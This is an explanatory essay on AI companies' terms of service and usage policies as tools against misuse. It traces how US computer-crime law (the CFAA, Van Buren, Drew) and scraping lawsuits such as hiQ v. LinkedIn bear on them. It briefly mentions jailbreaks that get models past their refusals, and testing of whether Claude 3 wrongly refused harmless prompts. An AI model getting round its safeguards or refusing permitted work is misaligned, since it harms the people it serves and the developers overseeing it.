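# Terms of Service as a Tool Against AI Misuse

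## What do AI companies' terms of service forbid, and why do companies rely on them?

Terms of service are the standard contract a person accepts to use an online service. AI companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) use this contract to forbid certain uses of their models, including designing weapons, running scams and training a rival system. Customers who break the rules can lose their accounts. Companies present these terms to policymakers as one of their main safeguards against misuse, though a contract seems a weak control on a technology that can produce almost any text, image or program on request.

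### The documents and how they fit together

An individual user first accepts a general agreement. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) covers registration, payment, ownership of the model's output and the handling of disputes, and requires users to follow a separate usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly allows people to use Claude only in compliance with the company's usage policy and its list of supported countries and regions.

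Business customers accept different contracts, but these include the same list of prohibited uses. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, the customer promises not to let its end users break OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's contract for schools incorporates the usage policy "by reference", which gives that separate document the same force as the contract's own text, so violating the policy is a breach of contract. The school must also help verify its identity and its use of the service.

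A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may have no user accounts to attach terms to. It can instead put its list of forbidden uses in the model's copyright licence, as Meta did with Llama 2. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used the Llama 2 licence. Klyman distinguishes these binding documents from model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models. A model card may list "out-of-scope" uses, but it is not a contract, and licences and terms of service generally do not refer to it.

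Almost all AI products come with terms of service. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. In the overwhelming majority, the provider could change the terms at any time but the user could not. Very few users read the terms. Newman and Sawicki cite 2014 research by Yannis Bakos and colleagues, in which 0.2% of a large sample of internet users clicked on a site's link to its terms. Terms can therefore do little to deter misuse by informing users. They help the company more by giving it the right to act against a user afterwards.

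### What the terms forbid

The prohibitions fall into three groups: harmful uses, commercial limits and access rules. OpenAI and Anthropic revised their lists in the autumn of 2026, and this section compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November.

Both lists consist mostly of harmful uses. Anthropic forbids, among other things, work on conventional, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, malware, incitement to violence, sexual content involving minors, fraud, disinformation, and tracking people without their consent. OpenAI forbids many of the same things in shorter phrases. But Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content, whereas OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and the sexualisation of minors but has no general ban on erotica. OpenAI also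 forbids political campaigning, lobbying and real-money gambling, none of which Anthropic forbids outright.

Both companies also allow some sensitive uses under certain conditions. In eleven areas, including law, medicine, credit and hiring, Anthropic requires that a qualified person review the model's advice or decision before it takes effect, and that the person affected be told AI was involved. If Claude controls hardware that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time, and limits on speed, force, dose and the like must work independently of the model's output. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions in a similar set of areas unless a human reviews them. The published rules do not always apply in full. Anthropic may tailor the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, and OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case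 by case.

The main commercial limit is a ban on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's general terms already barred customers from using output to develop competing models. The November version of its usage policy is far more detailed. It covers preparing training data, tasks and scoring rubrics, supplying labels or preferences, and filtering data, even when the person doing this work never trains the resulting model. Anthropic forbids using outputs to train any AI model without its permission, and its consumer terms extend the ban to any product that competes with its services.

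These restrictions on training are in tension with the clauses on ownership. OpenAI assigns to the user whatever rights it has in the output, and Anthropic does the same if the user complies with its terms. A customer may therefore own a text but lack permission to train a model on it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2025) count such restrictions among the "less noble" uses of contract, since companies that trained their models on other people's web pages now want to keep others from doing the same to them. OpenAI argues that training on its outputs can pass on a capability without the safeguards that went with it. Both motives may be real, but OpenAI's ban covers models intended as substitutes for its own, whether or not they are dangerous, which fits the commercial explanation better.

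Access rules govern who may use the service and on what terms. Both companies require accurate registration details and forbid customers from sharing an account. Anthropic forbids customers from returning through another account after a ban, reselling or relaying access to Claude without authorization, and providing access in violation of its policy on supported regions. OpenAI bars use in countries under a US embargo, and since November it has required prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Both companies also forbid users from circumventing safeguards, including through jailbreaks, which are prompts or methods that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing". Most of these rules don't prevent harm directly, but they help the companies enforce their other rules, because a ban achieves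 little against someone who can sign up again under another name.

### How the lists have changed since 2024

Klyman collected the policies that 30 AI developers, 19 of them based in the United States, had in place in April 2024, and identified 127 distinct categories of forbidden use. Half of the developers put their restrictions in general terms of service, ten in a standalone policy and five in a model licence. The most common explicit bans were on disinformation and harassment, with 26 each, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children, with 21 each. Only nine policies explicitly banned political content, eight banned medical advice, seven banned weapons and seven banned surveillance. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the categories, OpenAI's 46 and the start-up Writer's 14.

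The figure for weapons is low, but the 23 developers it leaves out may still have prohibited using their models to make weapons. Klyman recorded a category only where a policy used nearly identical wording, so a developer that banned violent or illegal uses in general terms could be left out of the weapons count. The totals are therefore a better measure of how specific a developer's rules were than of how much they prohibited. Klyman also found that developers alone decided what counted as acceptable use and rarely disclosed how they enforced their decisions.

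Both Anthropic and OpenAI now list weapons and several kinds of surveillance among their banned uses, and they allow medical advice only when a qualified or licensed professional is involved. Some of the additions reflect new model capabilities. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) introduced a section on attacks against computers and networks after the company had released agentic tools, which let Claude carry out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself. Anthropic made other changes in response to misuse it had seen. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic had already banned this through rules spread across four sections, and it has now combined them into one section on deceptive campaigns. That section also forbids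 customers to plant misleading content in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers.

The same update also loosened some rules, ending a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by political campaigns and taking journalism off the list of high-risk uses, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

### From refusal to lawsuit

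Developers begin enforcing their policies by using them to guide how they train their models. OpenAI reduced the amount of policy-violating material in GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. Klyman notes that Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 wrongly treated harmless prompts as policy violations. Most people who encounter the rules therefore probably do so when a model refuses a request or a filter blocks an answer. Anthropic says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

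Companies can also act against a user's account. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a warning, a change to the user's safety settings and suspension. Anthropic may now warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access if it only suspects a violation. OpenAI may suspend or delete an account if it determines that the user broke its rules or that the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (EconoTimes, 2026) described the steps for requests for child sexual abuse material, which run from a warning through a possible temporary suspension to permanent removal. Neither company's terms require it to take such steps in order, so a first offence can end in a ban, though both companies accept appeals. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

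China's interim measures on generative AI, adopted in July 2023, legally require providers to act against users' illegal activities by issuing warnings, limiting functions, and suspending or ending the service.

Besides banning users, companies can report them to outside authorities or go to court. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise in their usage policies to report child sexual abuse material, Anthropic to "relevant authorities" and OpenAI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. Neither policy includes a similar promise for other crimes. OpenAI sends most disputes to arbitration, a private substitute for a court, but keeps the right to ask a judge for an order to stop abuse of its services. Anthropic's consumers agree to cover any losses their breach causes the company. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no model developer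 had yet tried to enforce such terms through damages or a court order, and they doubted that the terms would hold up in court.

### Why contract became the default

Companies rely heavily on a contract they may never take to court because the alternatives are weak. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers have bypassed technical safeguards in many ways, and that some misuse is impossible for any safeguard to catch. A phishing email, for example, can be word for word the same as an honest one and differ only in the sender's purpose. Intellectual property law gives little help, since the companies probably own no rights in what their models produce. That leaves the terms as their main hope of private enforcement.

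OpenAI used a stricter method until October 2022, when developers who wanted to build an application on its models had to submit it and wait for approval. According to the changelog in its usage policy, the company dropped the wait that month and the duty to register applications in November, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Advance approval requires someone to review each application, which is hard to sustain for a mass product, while a standard contract covers every new customer at almost no cost. Approval has since returned for narrow purposes. OpenAI requires it for national security and law enforcement work, and Anthropic runs verification programmes through which security and life-science users can apply for adjusted safeguards.

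In practice, a company can enforce its terms mostly because it controls the servers that run its model. It can cut off a user without going to court, and the terms mainly serve as its stated reason for doing so. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot cut off their access, and Henderson and Lemley know of no reliable way to prevent harmful modification of released weights. The developer can then enforce the licence only through legal action.

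Meta nonetheless cited its licence terms to the US government as a safeguard. In February 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) requested comments on models with widely available weights. It asked, among other things, whether open models could reduce equity in AI systems that affect people's rights and safety, for example in health care or criminal justice. Meta replied, in a passage that Henderson and Lemley quote, that it had published guides to responsible use and that its Llama 2 policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases". In that passage, Meta did not describe any way to detect or stop violations.

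Officials have taken up the same idea. NTIA's subsequent report included the option of having a government agency review and approve model licences before a developer releases the weights. California's legislature went further and made certain responsible-use terms mandatory in the state's AI Transparency Act. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but Klyman observed that it does not require providers to enforce those policies.

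## Is breaking a website's terms of service a computer crime?

Losing an account is a mild penalty. If breaking a service's terms also violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, a misuser could be prosecuted, and the company could sue under the Act as well as for breach of contract. American prosecutors and companies have argued that it does, but courts have now mostly rejected that argument. Someone who keeps using a service after its owner has told them to stop may still be breaking the law, though judges disagree about when.

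### The statute and its undefined word

Congress passed the first version of the law in 1984, reportedly after President Reagan saw *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager accidentally connects to the computer that controls US nuclear weapons. Congress substantially rewrote the law in 1986. The statute prohibits several kinds of conduct by a person who accesses a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access". Lawyers often call both unauthorized access. The law does not use the word "hacking", as Berris (2023) notes in *Cybercrime and the Law*, a guide for members of Congress.

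The provision that matters most for terms of service, section 1030(a)(2), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". Courts treat every computer connected to the internet as protected, so the servers behind ChatGPT or Claude qualify, and a person who loads a page or reads an answer has obtained information. Liability therefore depends mostly on whether the person had authorization, a word the statute does not define. It does define exceeding authorized access, as using permitted access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Supreme Court later decided a case largely on the meaning of "so" in that phrase.

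A breach of this provision can be a crime even if the computer's owner loses nothing, but a private lawsuit requires proof of loss. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's note on a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond it, thereby obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Courts must read the statute the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a ruling in a lawsuit between two companies also affects what counts as a crime.

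### A prosecution built on MySpace's terms

*United States v. Drew* tested whether breaching a website's terms is itself a crime. According to the indictment, Lori Drew and others created a MySpace profile in 2006 for an invented 16-year-old boy. They used it to flirt with a 13-year-old girl who had been a classmate of Drew's daughter. They later turned on the girl, and she killed herself the same day. Prosecutors charged Drew under the CFAA, arguing that her use of the site was unauthorized because the fake profile broke MySpace's terms. They conceded that they had no other basis for calling it unauthorized. The jury acquitted Drew of the felony, which required that the access serve to inflict emotional distress, but convicted her of the misdemeanour, which required only unauthorized access.

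Judge George Wu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California threw out the convictions in August 2009, but he accepted the first half of the prosecution's theory (*Decision on Defendant's F.R.Crim.P. 29(c) Motion*, 2009). He reasoned that a website's owner may set conditions on its use in written terms, as most courts that had considered the question agreed. An intentional breach of those terms could therefore make access unauthorized.

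He rejected the second half under the Constitution's void-for-vagueness doctrine, which requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits and give police and prosecutors at least minimal guidelines. People who break a contract expect a lawsuit at worst. MySpace's terms banned everything from criminal activity to chain letters without indicating which breaches ended a member's permission to use the site. If any breach was enough, the website's owner would in effect be writing criminal law, in phrases as loose as "unfair" content, and could change it at any time. Contract law added uncertainty, since the terms sent disputes to arbitration and a breach did not automatically end the agreement.

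Wu thought the lack of guidelines was the more serious defect. Under the government's theory, prosecutors could charge a lonely person who lied about their height, or a parent who messaged friends to sell a daughter's Girl Scout cookies. The girl who died had also broken the terms, because MySpace required members to be at least 14. The government replied that the law reached only people who acted intentionally. Wu answered that this requirement would not narrow the law if a conscious breach of the terms satisfied it.

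The decision came from a trial court and did not bind other courts, and Wu left room for companies to bring civil claims over a breach of terms. But his objections closely fit AI companies' contracts, which also ban both serious wrongs, such as weapons work, and minor ones, such as sharing an account. Most providers can also change their terms at any time.

### Use limits and revocation

Before 2021, the federal appeals courts, each of which covers a region called a circuit, disagreed about what it means to exceed authorized access. The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits took a broad view, under which a person with permission to use a computer could break the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. The First Circuit wrote in 2003 that an explicit statement on a website could establish a lack of authorization. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits thought Congress had aimed the statute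 at hacking, and applied it only to people who had no permission to access the computer or who opened files they had no permission to see.

The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and its cases did most to separate breaking a rule from losing permission. David Nosal had left an executive search firm to start a rival business, and former colleagues who still worked there downloaded data for him from the firm's confidential database. They had valid logins, but company policy forbade this use. In 2012 the court held that exceeding authorized access "does not extend to violations of use restrictions". After the colleagues also left and the firm withdrew their logins, the group got into the database with the password of an assistant who had stayed. In 2016 the court upheld Nosal's conviction for access without authorization, because the firm had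 ended the group's permission to use the database.

The court applied similar reasoning to a website in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, also in 2016. Power Ventures ran a service that collected a person's social media contacts in one place, and Facebook users gave it their login details. Facebook sent Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter, but the company carried on. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), another law firm's commentary, the court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have willingly shared their credentials, and that continued access after the letter is unauthorized. The court also made clear that breaking a website's terms of use does not, on its own, create liability under the CFAA.

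In the Ninth Circuit, breaking a website's terms of service did not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but continuing to access the site after the company explicitly revoked permission could.

### Van Buren v. United States

The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, could search a law enforcement database of licence plates with his own login, but his department allowed him to use it only for police work. Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* recounts that a local man with a bad reputation asked him to look up a plate to find out whether its owner was an undercover officer. The man was secretly working with the police, and the plate was fictitious. Van Buren ran the search for money, knowing it broke the rules, and a jury convicted him under the CFAA.

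Both sides agreed that Van Buren had authorization to use the database, so they argued over whether he was "entitled so to obtain" the record. The government took "so" to mean in that particular manner or circumstance, which would entitle him to the record only for police work. Van Buren took "so" to refer to the only manner the definition had already mentioned, using a computer that the person may access. On that reading, someone whose login properly opens a record is entitled to obtain it for any reason.

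Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, chose the second reading. Mann, in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, sets out her main objections to the first. It would import limits from any law or private agreement, although nothing earlier in the definition refers to them. It would also make it a crime for an employee to open a folder in the afternoon for a bad reason, even if opening the same folder that morning for a good reason was lawful. The government countered that Van Buren's reading made the word "so" redundant. Barrett replied that "so" distinguishes information on a computer from the same information on paper. An employee who may read the paper file but not the electronic copy breaks the law only by opening the electronic copy.

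Barrett also looked at how the statute's two bans fit together. The ban on access without authorization targets outsiders who have no right to enter a computer, and the ban on exceeding authorized access targets insiders who enter a part of it that is closed to them. For both, she wrote, liability depends on "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter the system, and either can or cannot enter a given area within it. Van Buren could enter the area he used. The government's approach would have applied purpose limits to insiders but not to outsiders, and the government could not explain why Congress would want that.

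Barrett also wrote that if every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" would be criminals, including people who embellish a dating profile or use a pseudonym on Facebook. The outside briefs had focused mostly on such consequences, while she used them as further support for a reading she had already reached from the text. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with two others, thought that whether a person is entitled to something always depends on the circumstances. He argued that someone who may enter land for one purpose but enters it for another is a trespasser, and that the same should apply to computers.

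The Congressional Research Service report *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concludes that the Supreme Court's decision in that case appears in many respects to rule out liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for merely breaching terms of service. Courts have followed the decision's approach in workplace cases. In 2025 the Third Circuit held in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* that the CFAA does not cover violations of an employer's computer-use rules, according to the law firm Proskauer.

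AI companies' terms mostly prohibit using a model for certain purposes. A subscriber who asks a model to write phishing emails has permission to use the account but is using it for a prohibited purpose, which puts them in much the same position as Van Buren. The company can close the account for this breach, but the breach alone is very unlikely to violate the CFAA. The phishing can still be a crime under the federal wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to defraud people over electronic networks and does not require unauthorized access to a computer.

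### Can words close a gate?

In footnote 8 of the majority opinion, Barrett wrote that the Court "need not address" whether only technical limits on access, such as passwords, count as gates, or whether limits in contracts or policies do too. Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer-crime prosecutor whose brief the footnote cites, had urged the Court to consider only technical limits. Kerr (2021) wrote in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* that the footnote puzzled him because the Court had just refused to enforce a policy.

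The Congressional Research Service describes several ways to make sense of it. A written rule might count if it closes off an area entirely instead of limiting what people may use it for. An employee who plays solitaire on a work computer despite a business-only rule would then be safe, but one who opens a games folder that the employer has closed to everyone might not be, even if the folder has no password. Written rules might also help a court interpret a technical barrier. For example, a password on a page may not exclude anyone if the company gives it out freely. Or the justices may have wanted to leave room for earlier decisions like *Power Ventures*, in which a letter revoked permission.

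The case for requiring a technical gate starts with the next footnote in the opinion, where Barrett linked authorization to authentication, meaning a check of whether a user's credentials let them past a point of entry. Kerr thinks this is the best test. He reads *Van Buren* as making the CFAA a law of trespass, so courts must distinguish real barriers from speed bumps, and a promise not to do something is not a barrier. A technical test is also harder to manipulate. The government had argued that a rule against using a database for non-police purposes could be an access restriction, unlike a rule about what officers did with the information afterwards. The Court was not persuaded. In its commentary on the case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, infers from this that companies will not easily create a crime through clever drafting. If they could, a lawyer could change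 "do not use this service for X" to "you may not access this service for X" and restore the liability the majority had removed.

Ohm makes the best argument on the other side, though he expects courts to find liability on the basis of terms alone rarely, if ever. He observes that the terms in past cases all limited purposes or circumstances, and that a rule buried in a contract nobody reads is nothing like a gate, which people can see from a distance. He would treat a cease-and-desist letter differently. He argues that a password matters only because the law gives effect to the owner's decision to exclude someone, not because code is a natural fact that deserves special respect. A letter expresses the same decision, and the owner has had to identify the person, find them and tell them plainly to stay out, so he thinks the law should give it the same force.

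That answers part of Wu's objection in *Drew*, since nobody who has read such a letter can complain of a lack of notice. It does less to answer his worry about private parties defining crimes. A platform could send letters only to the journalists and researchers it dislikes, and the same access would then be a crime for them and lawful for everyone else. This seems to me the main weakness of Ohm's position for websites that anyone can read. It matters less for services that require an account, as most AI services do, because a company that bans someone normally disables their login as well as telling them to leave. Both approaches then treat the old account as closed, but they give different results if the banned person opens a new one.

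Lower courts have disagreed. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a dispute over the copying of public profiles, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that a cease-and-desist letter did not make access to a public website unauthorized. According to Berris, two federal trial judges in Utah were more willing to consider factors other than passwords. One thought a jury could find access unauthorized where a person guessed the addresses of obviously sensitive pages that had no password. The other accepted that someone could lack authorization if they kept using a website in violation of its terms and several cease-and-desist letters.

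### The Justice Department's charging policy

Justice Department policy limits federal prosecutors more than the statute might. The department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual revised in May 2022, bars them from charging a person with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. This includes services where people can register without human approval, free or for a fee, as they can for an ordinary chatbot account. Prosecutors also may not argue that a contract automatically withdrew the user's permission when the user broke it. The department's examples, which are close to Barrett's and Wu's, are a false dating profile, a fictional account on a housing website, and a pseudonym on a social network that bans them.

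To bring such a charge, prosecutors must show that code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts, and that the defendant knowingly entered an area that was completely off limits. Written rules still have a small role, because a contract can put a particular file or account off limits by barring someone from it in all circumstances. Misusing information that a person had permission to obtain is not enough for a charge. This excludes the typical case of AI misuse, in which someone legitimately gets an answer from a model and then does harm with it.

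The department is stricter about revoked permission. If the owner expressly withdraws permission, for example through an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that the defendant receives and understands, prosecutors will treat any later access as unauthorized. This position is closer to *Power Ventures* and Ohm's view than to Kerr's, and Proskauer noted that the policy is not entirely consistent with *hiQ*.

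Prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research, which means testing or fixing security flaws mainly to make systems safer and in a way designed to avoid harm. Researchers who feared prosecution for breaking websites' terms had already sued the government in *Sandvig v. Barr*.

The policy was still in effect in May 2026, when the manual still included it, dated 2022. But it is a weaker protection than a court ruling. Defendants cannot enforce it, and Proskauer noted that a later administration could amend it and that it does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. All fifty states have their own computer misuse laws.

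### The $5,000 question

A company suing under the CFAA must also prove a loss. The statute defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim", expressly including the costs of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems, as well as revenue lost through an interruption of service. Companies usually spend money finding out who got in and how, even when the intruder has damaged nothing, and it is disputed whether that spending counts as a loss.

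The difficulty comes from *Van Buren*, in which Barrett supported her reading of authorization by observing that the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. Some judges concluded that a plaintiff without such harm has no loss. The Ninth Circuit read *Van Buren* that way in a footnote to *hiQ*. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a CFAA claim by X, formerly Twitter, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had criticised it, partly because the cost of X's internal investigation was not a technological harm.

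The Tenth Circuit, which covers Utah and several neighbouring states, disagreed in January 2026 in *Moxie Pest Control (Utah), LLC v. Nielsen*. Moxie and its rival Aptive sold pest control door to door and competed for the same student sales staff. Moxie kept its sales figures in password-protected software. Aptive's sales president gave a former Aptive employee $2,000 and a pair of Nike trainers to join Moxie, get a login and hand it over, then repeatedly copied Moxie's records for use in recruiting. Moxie claimed more than $5,000 for an investigation into who had done this, how, and how far they had got. The trial court dismissed the claim because the investigation had found no harm to Moxie's systems.

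The appeals court reinstated it. The judges pointed out that the statute lists the cost of responding to an offence, and that only a few of the dozen or so ways to break the CFAA require any damage to a computer. They reasoned that Barrett's remark explained why misusing a system that one may access is not a violation, and did not limit what a victim can recover after a violation. The Fourth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits had counted investigation costs before *Van Buren*. The Tenth Circuit did limit which costs count. A victim can include costs that are reasonably necessary to identify the intruder or the method of entry, but not the cost of finding out how a competitor used the information, because that is a business harm.

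The limit could matter to AI companies, which forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train rival models. By analogy, a developer could count what it spent tracing an intruder's accounts, but not what it spent finding out whether its model's answers had been used in a competitor's product.

McCarthy, in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm*, argues that the decision makes the $5,000 loss threshold almost meaningless. Any plaintiff with a lawyer and a security contractor can spend that much in a morning, and in March 2026 a federal court in New Jersey accepted 25 hours of a plaintiff's own time as a loss. McCarthy also finds the reasoning circular, since a company can object to a harmless use of its platform, pay for an investigation, and then claim the bill as its injury. Courts that want more detail have sometimes had good reason, as in a New York case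 where the supposed investigation only confirmed what the plaintiff already knew.

I think he is right about the money but overstates the danger when he warns that *Moxie* could make ordinary software integrations criminal. The loss threshold applies to lawsuits, and the basic offence has never required a loss. A plaintiff must still prove unauthorized access, which Aptive did not dispute on appeal because its sales president had used someone else's password. *Moxie* makes authorization the main obstacle for a plaintiff in a civil case, and a customer who breaks a usage policy while logged in to their own account probably still has authorized access.

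McCarthy expected the Ninth Circuit to clarify the matter in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The court decided that appeal in August 2026 on a different ground and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, did not address whether Amazon had met the $5,000 requirement. The stricter *hiQ* footnote therefore remains in place in the circuit where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

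## Did terms of service stop web scrapers?

Terms of service did little on their own to stop web scrapers. Websites have used them for more than two decades to ban scraping, the automated collection of data from their pages, and no other kind of misuse has a longer record of how well such contracts work. Scrapers usually carried on until the website sued them, put the data behind a login, blocked their software or sold them a licence, and none of these remedies was complete.

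### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs was a small analytics company that scraped public profiles on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. It sold employers reports on their own staff, including predictions of who was likely to leave. LinkedIn's user agreement banned scraping, and on 23 May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter. hiQ responded by suing LinkedIn for unfair competition two weeks later, according to hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), the joint filing that eventually ended the case.

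hiQ won the early rounds. In 2017 the trial court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case, which stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ's access to public profiles. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2021 so that the judges could reconsider it after *Van Buren*, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order again in April 2022. Proskauer called the case "a litigation odyssey".

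The Ninth Circuit based its rulings on the CFAA. As Proskauer summarises the rule, collecting data from a site that is generally open to the public is not access "without authorization". LinkedIn's letter therefore had nothing to revoke. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the data was protected by Facebook's passwords. The judges did not decide whether hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn, but they listed breach of contract among the claims that a website might still bring against a scraper.

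LinkedIn pursued that claim. In August 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, dissolved the injunction because hiQ was no longer a going concern. That autumn he ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement clearly and enforceably prohibited scraping and fake accounts. hiQ had breached it by using its own scraping software and by paying contract workers, known as "turkers", to look at profiles.

Commentators disagreed about how much LinkedIn had won. *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, treats the ruling as an outright victory for LinkedIn on the contract. Neuburger's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022) calls it mixed, because Chen mostly declined to give either side a final judgment on the contract and CFAA claims. hiQ could still raise defences based on fairness, such as that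 LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years before objecting. The joint filing supports Neuburger's reading, since it records that Chen granted LinkedIn's motion only in part.

The case never reached trial. In December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. It had to delete its scraping code and all the profile data it held, and it could no longer collect data from LinkedIn by automated means, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) reports that the court entered the judgment. hiQ also conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, partly because hiQ had used fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) points out that these concessions set no precedent because the parties agreed to them. The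 Ninth Circuit's rule on public pages still stands.

LinkedIn's contract proved enforceable against hiQ, but the case took more than five years, and a court order prevented LinkedIn from blocking hiQ for most of that time. By the time Judge Chen found a breach, hiQ had already gone out of business.

### Logged in or logged out

Chen also decided *Meta v. Bright Data*, in which the contract claim failed. Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells scraping tools and datasets, including data from Facebook and Instagram. It had accounts on both services, so it had accepted their terms, which prohibited automated collection. Meta sued for breach of contract in January 2023.

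In January 2024 Chen ruled for Bright Data. He held that Meta's terms, which governed a person's "use" of Facebook and Instagram, did not cover collecting public pages while logged out. Meta therefore needed evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and it had none. It pointed out that Bright Data's tools could get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Chen answered that a site can put a CAPTCHA in front of a public page too, so getting past one does not prove that anyone logged in. Meta also argued that its ban on scraping still applied after Bright Data's accounts ended. Chen rejected this argument, which would have barred the company from scraping public pages indefinitely because it had once signed up. Meta dropped the rest of the case a month after the ruling.

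A company can get around part of this ruling by stating in its terms that the scraping ban covers logged-out visitors. But a visitor who never signs up has a good argument that they never agreed to those terms. Copyright law can also defeat a scraping ban, as it did in 2024 when X lost a similar suit against Bright Data.

Most AI services are on the stronger side of Chen's line. To use Claude through an account, a customer has to accept the terms and log in, and each request is then tied to that account.

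### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit sued the AI developer Anthropic in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped its discussion forums to train Claude. According to Reddit, the bots visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it was blocking them. Reddit brought five claims under state law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interference with property, here Reddit's servers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition.

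None of these is a copyright claim. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, notes that this gives Reddit an advantage, because fair use, which helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* reported Anthropic's reply that the suit was in substance a copyright case. Anthropic moved the suit to federal court in July 2025 because only federal courts can hear copyright cases.

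Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back on 30 March 2026. She accepted that Reddit's content was the kind of work copyright covers, but she held that each claim involved something more than copying. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) sets out her reasons. Reddit's user agreement restricts scraping for commercial use, which goes beyond what copyright law forbids. The interference claim concerns Reddit's privacy promises to its users.

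Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case, so the parts of her order that read as if Reddit had already won, including a statement that the agreement binds both companies, carry less weight than they seem to. She also relied on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer, and federal judges must resolve doubts about whether a case belongs in federal court in favour of the state court. Anthropic's lawyer told her that the contract was only "an allegation of a bargain".

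Anthropic then asked the state court to dismiss the claims on the same copyright ground. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August 2026, fourteen months after Reddit sued, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reported that he seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule.

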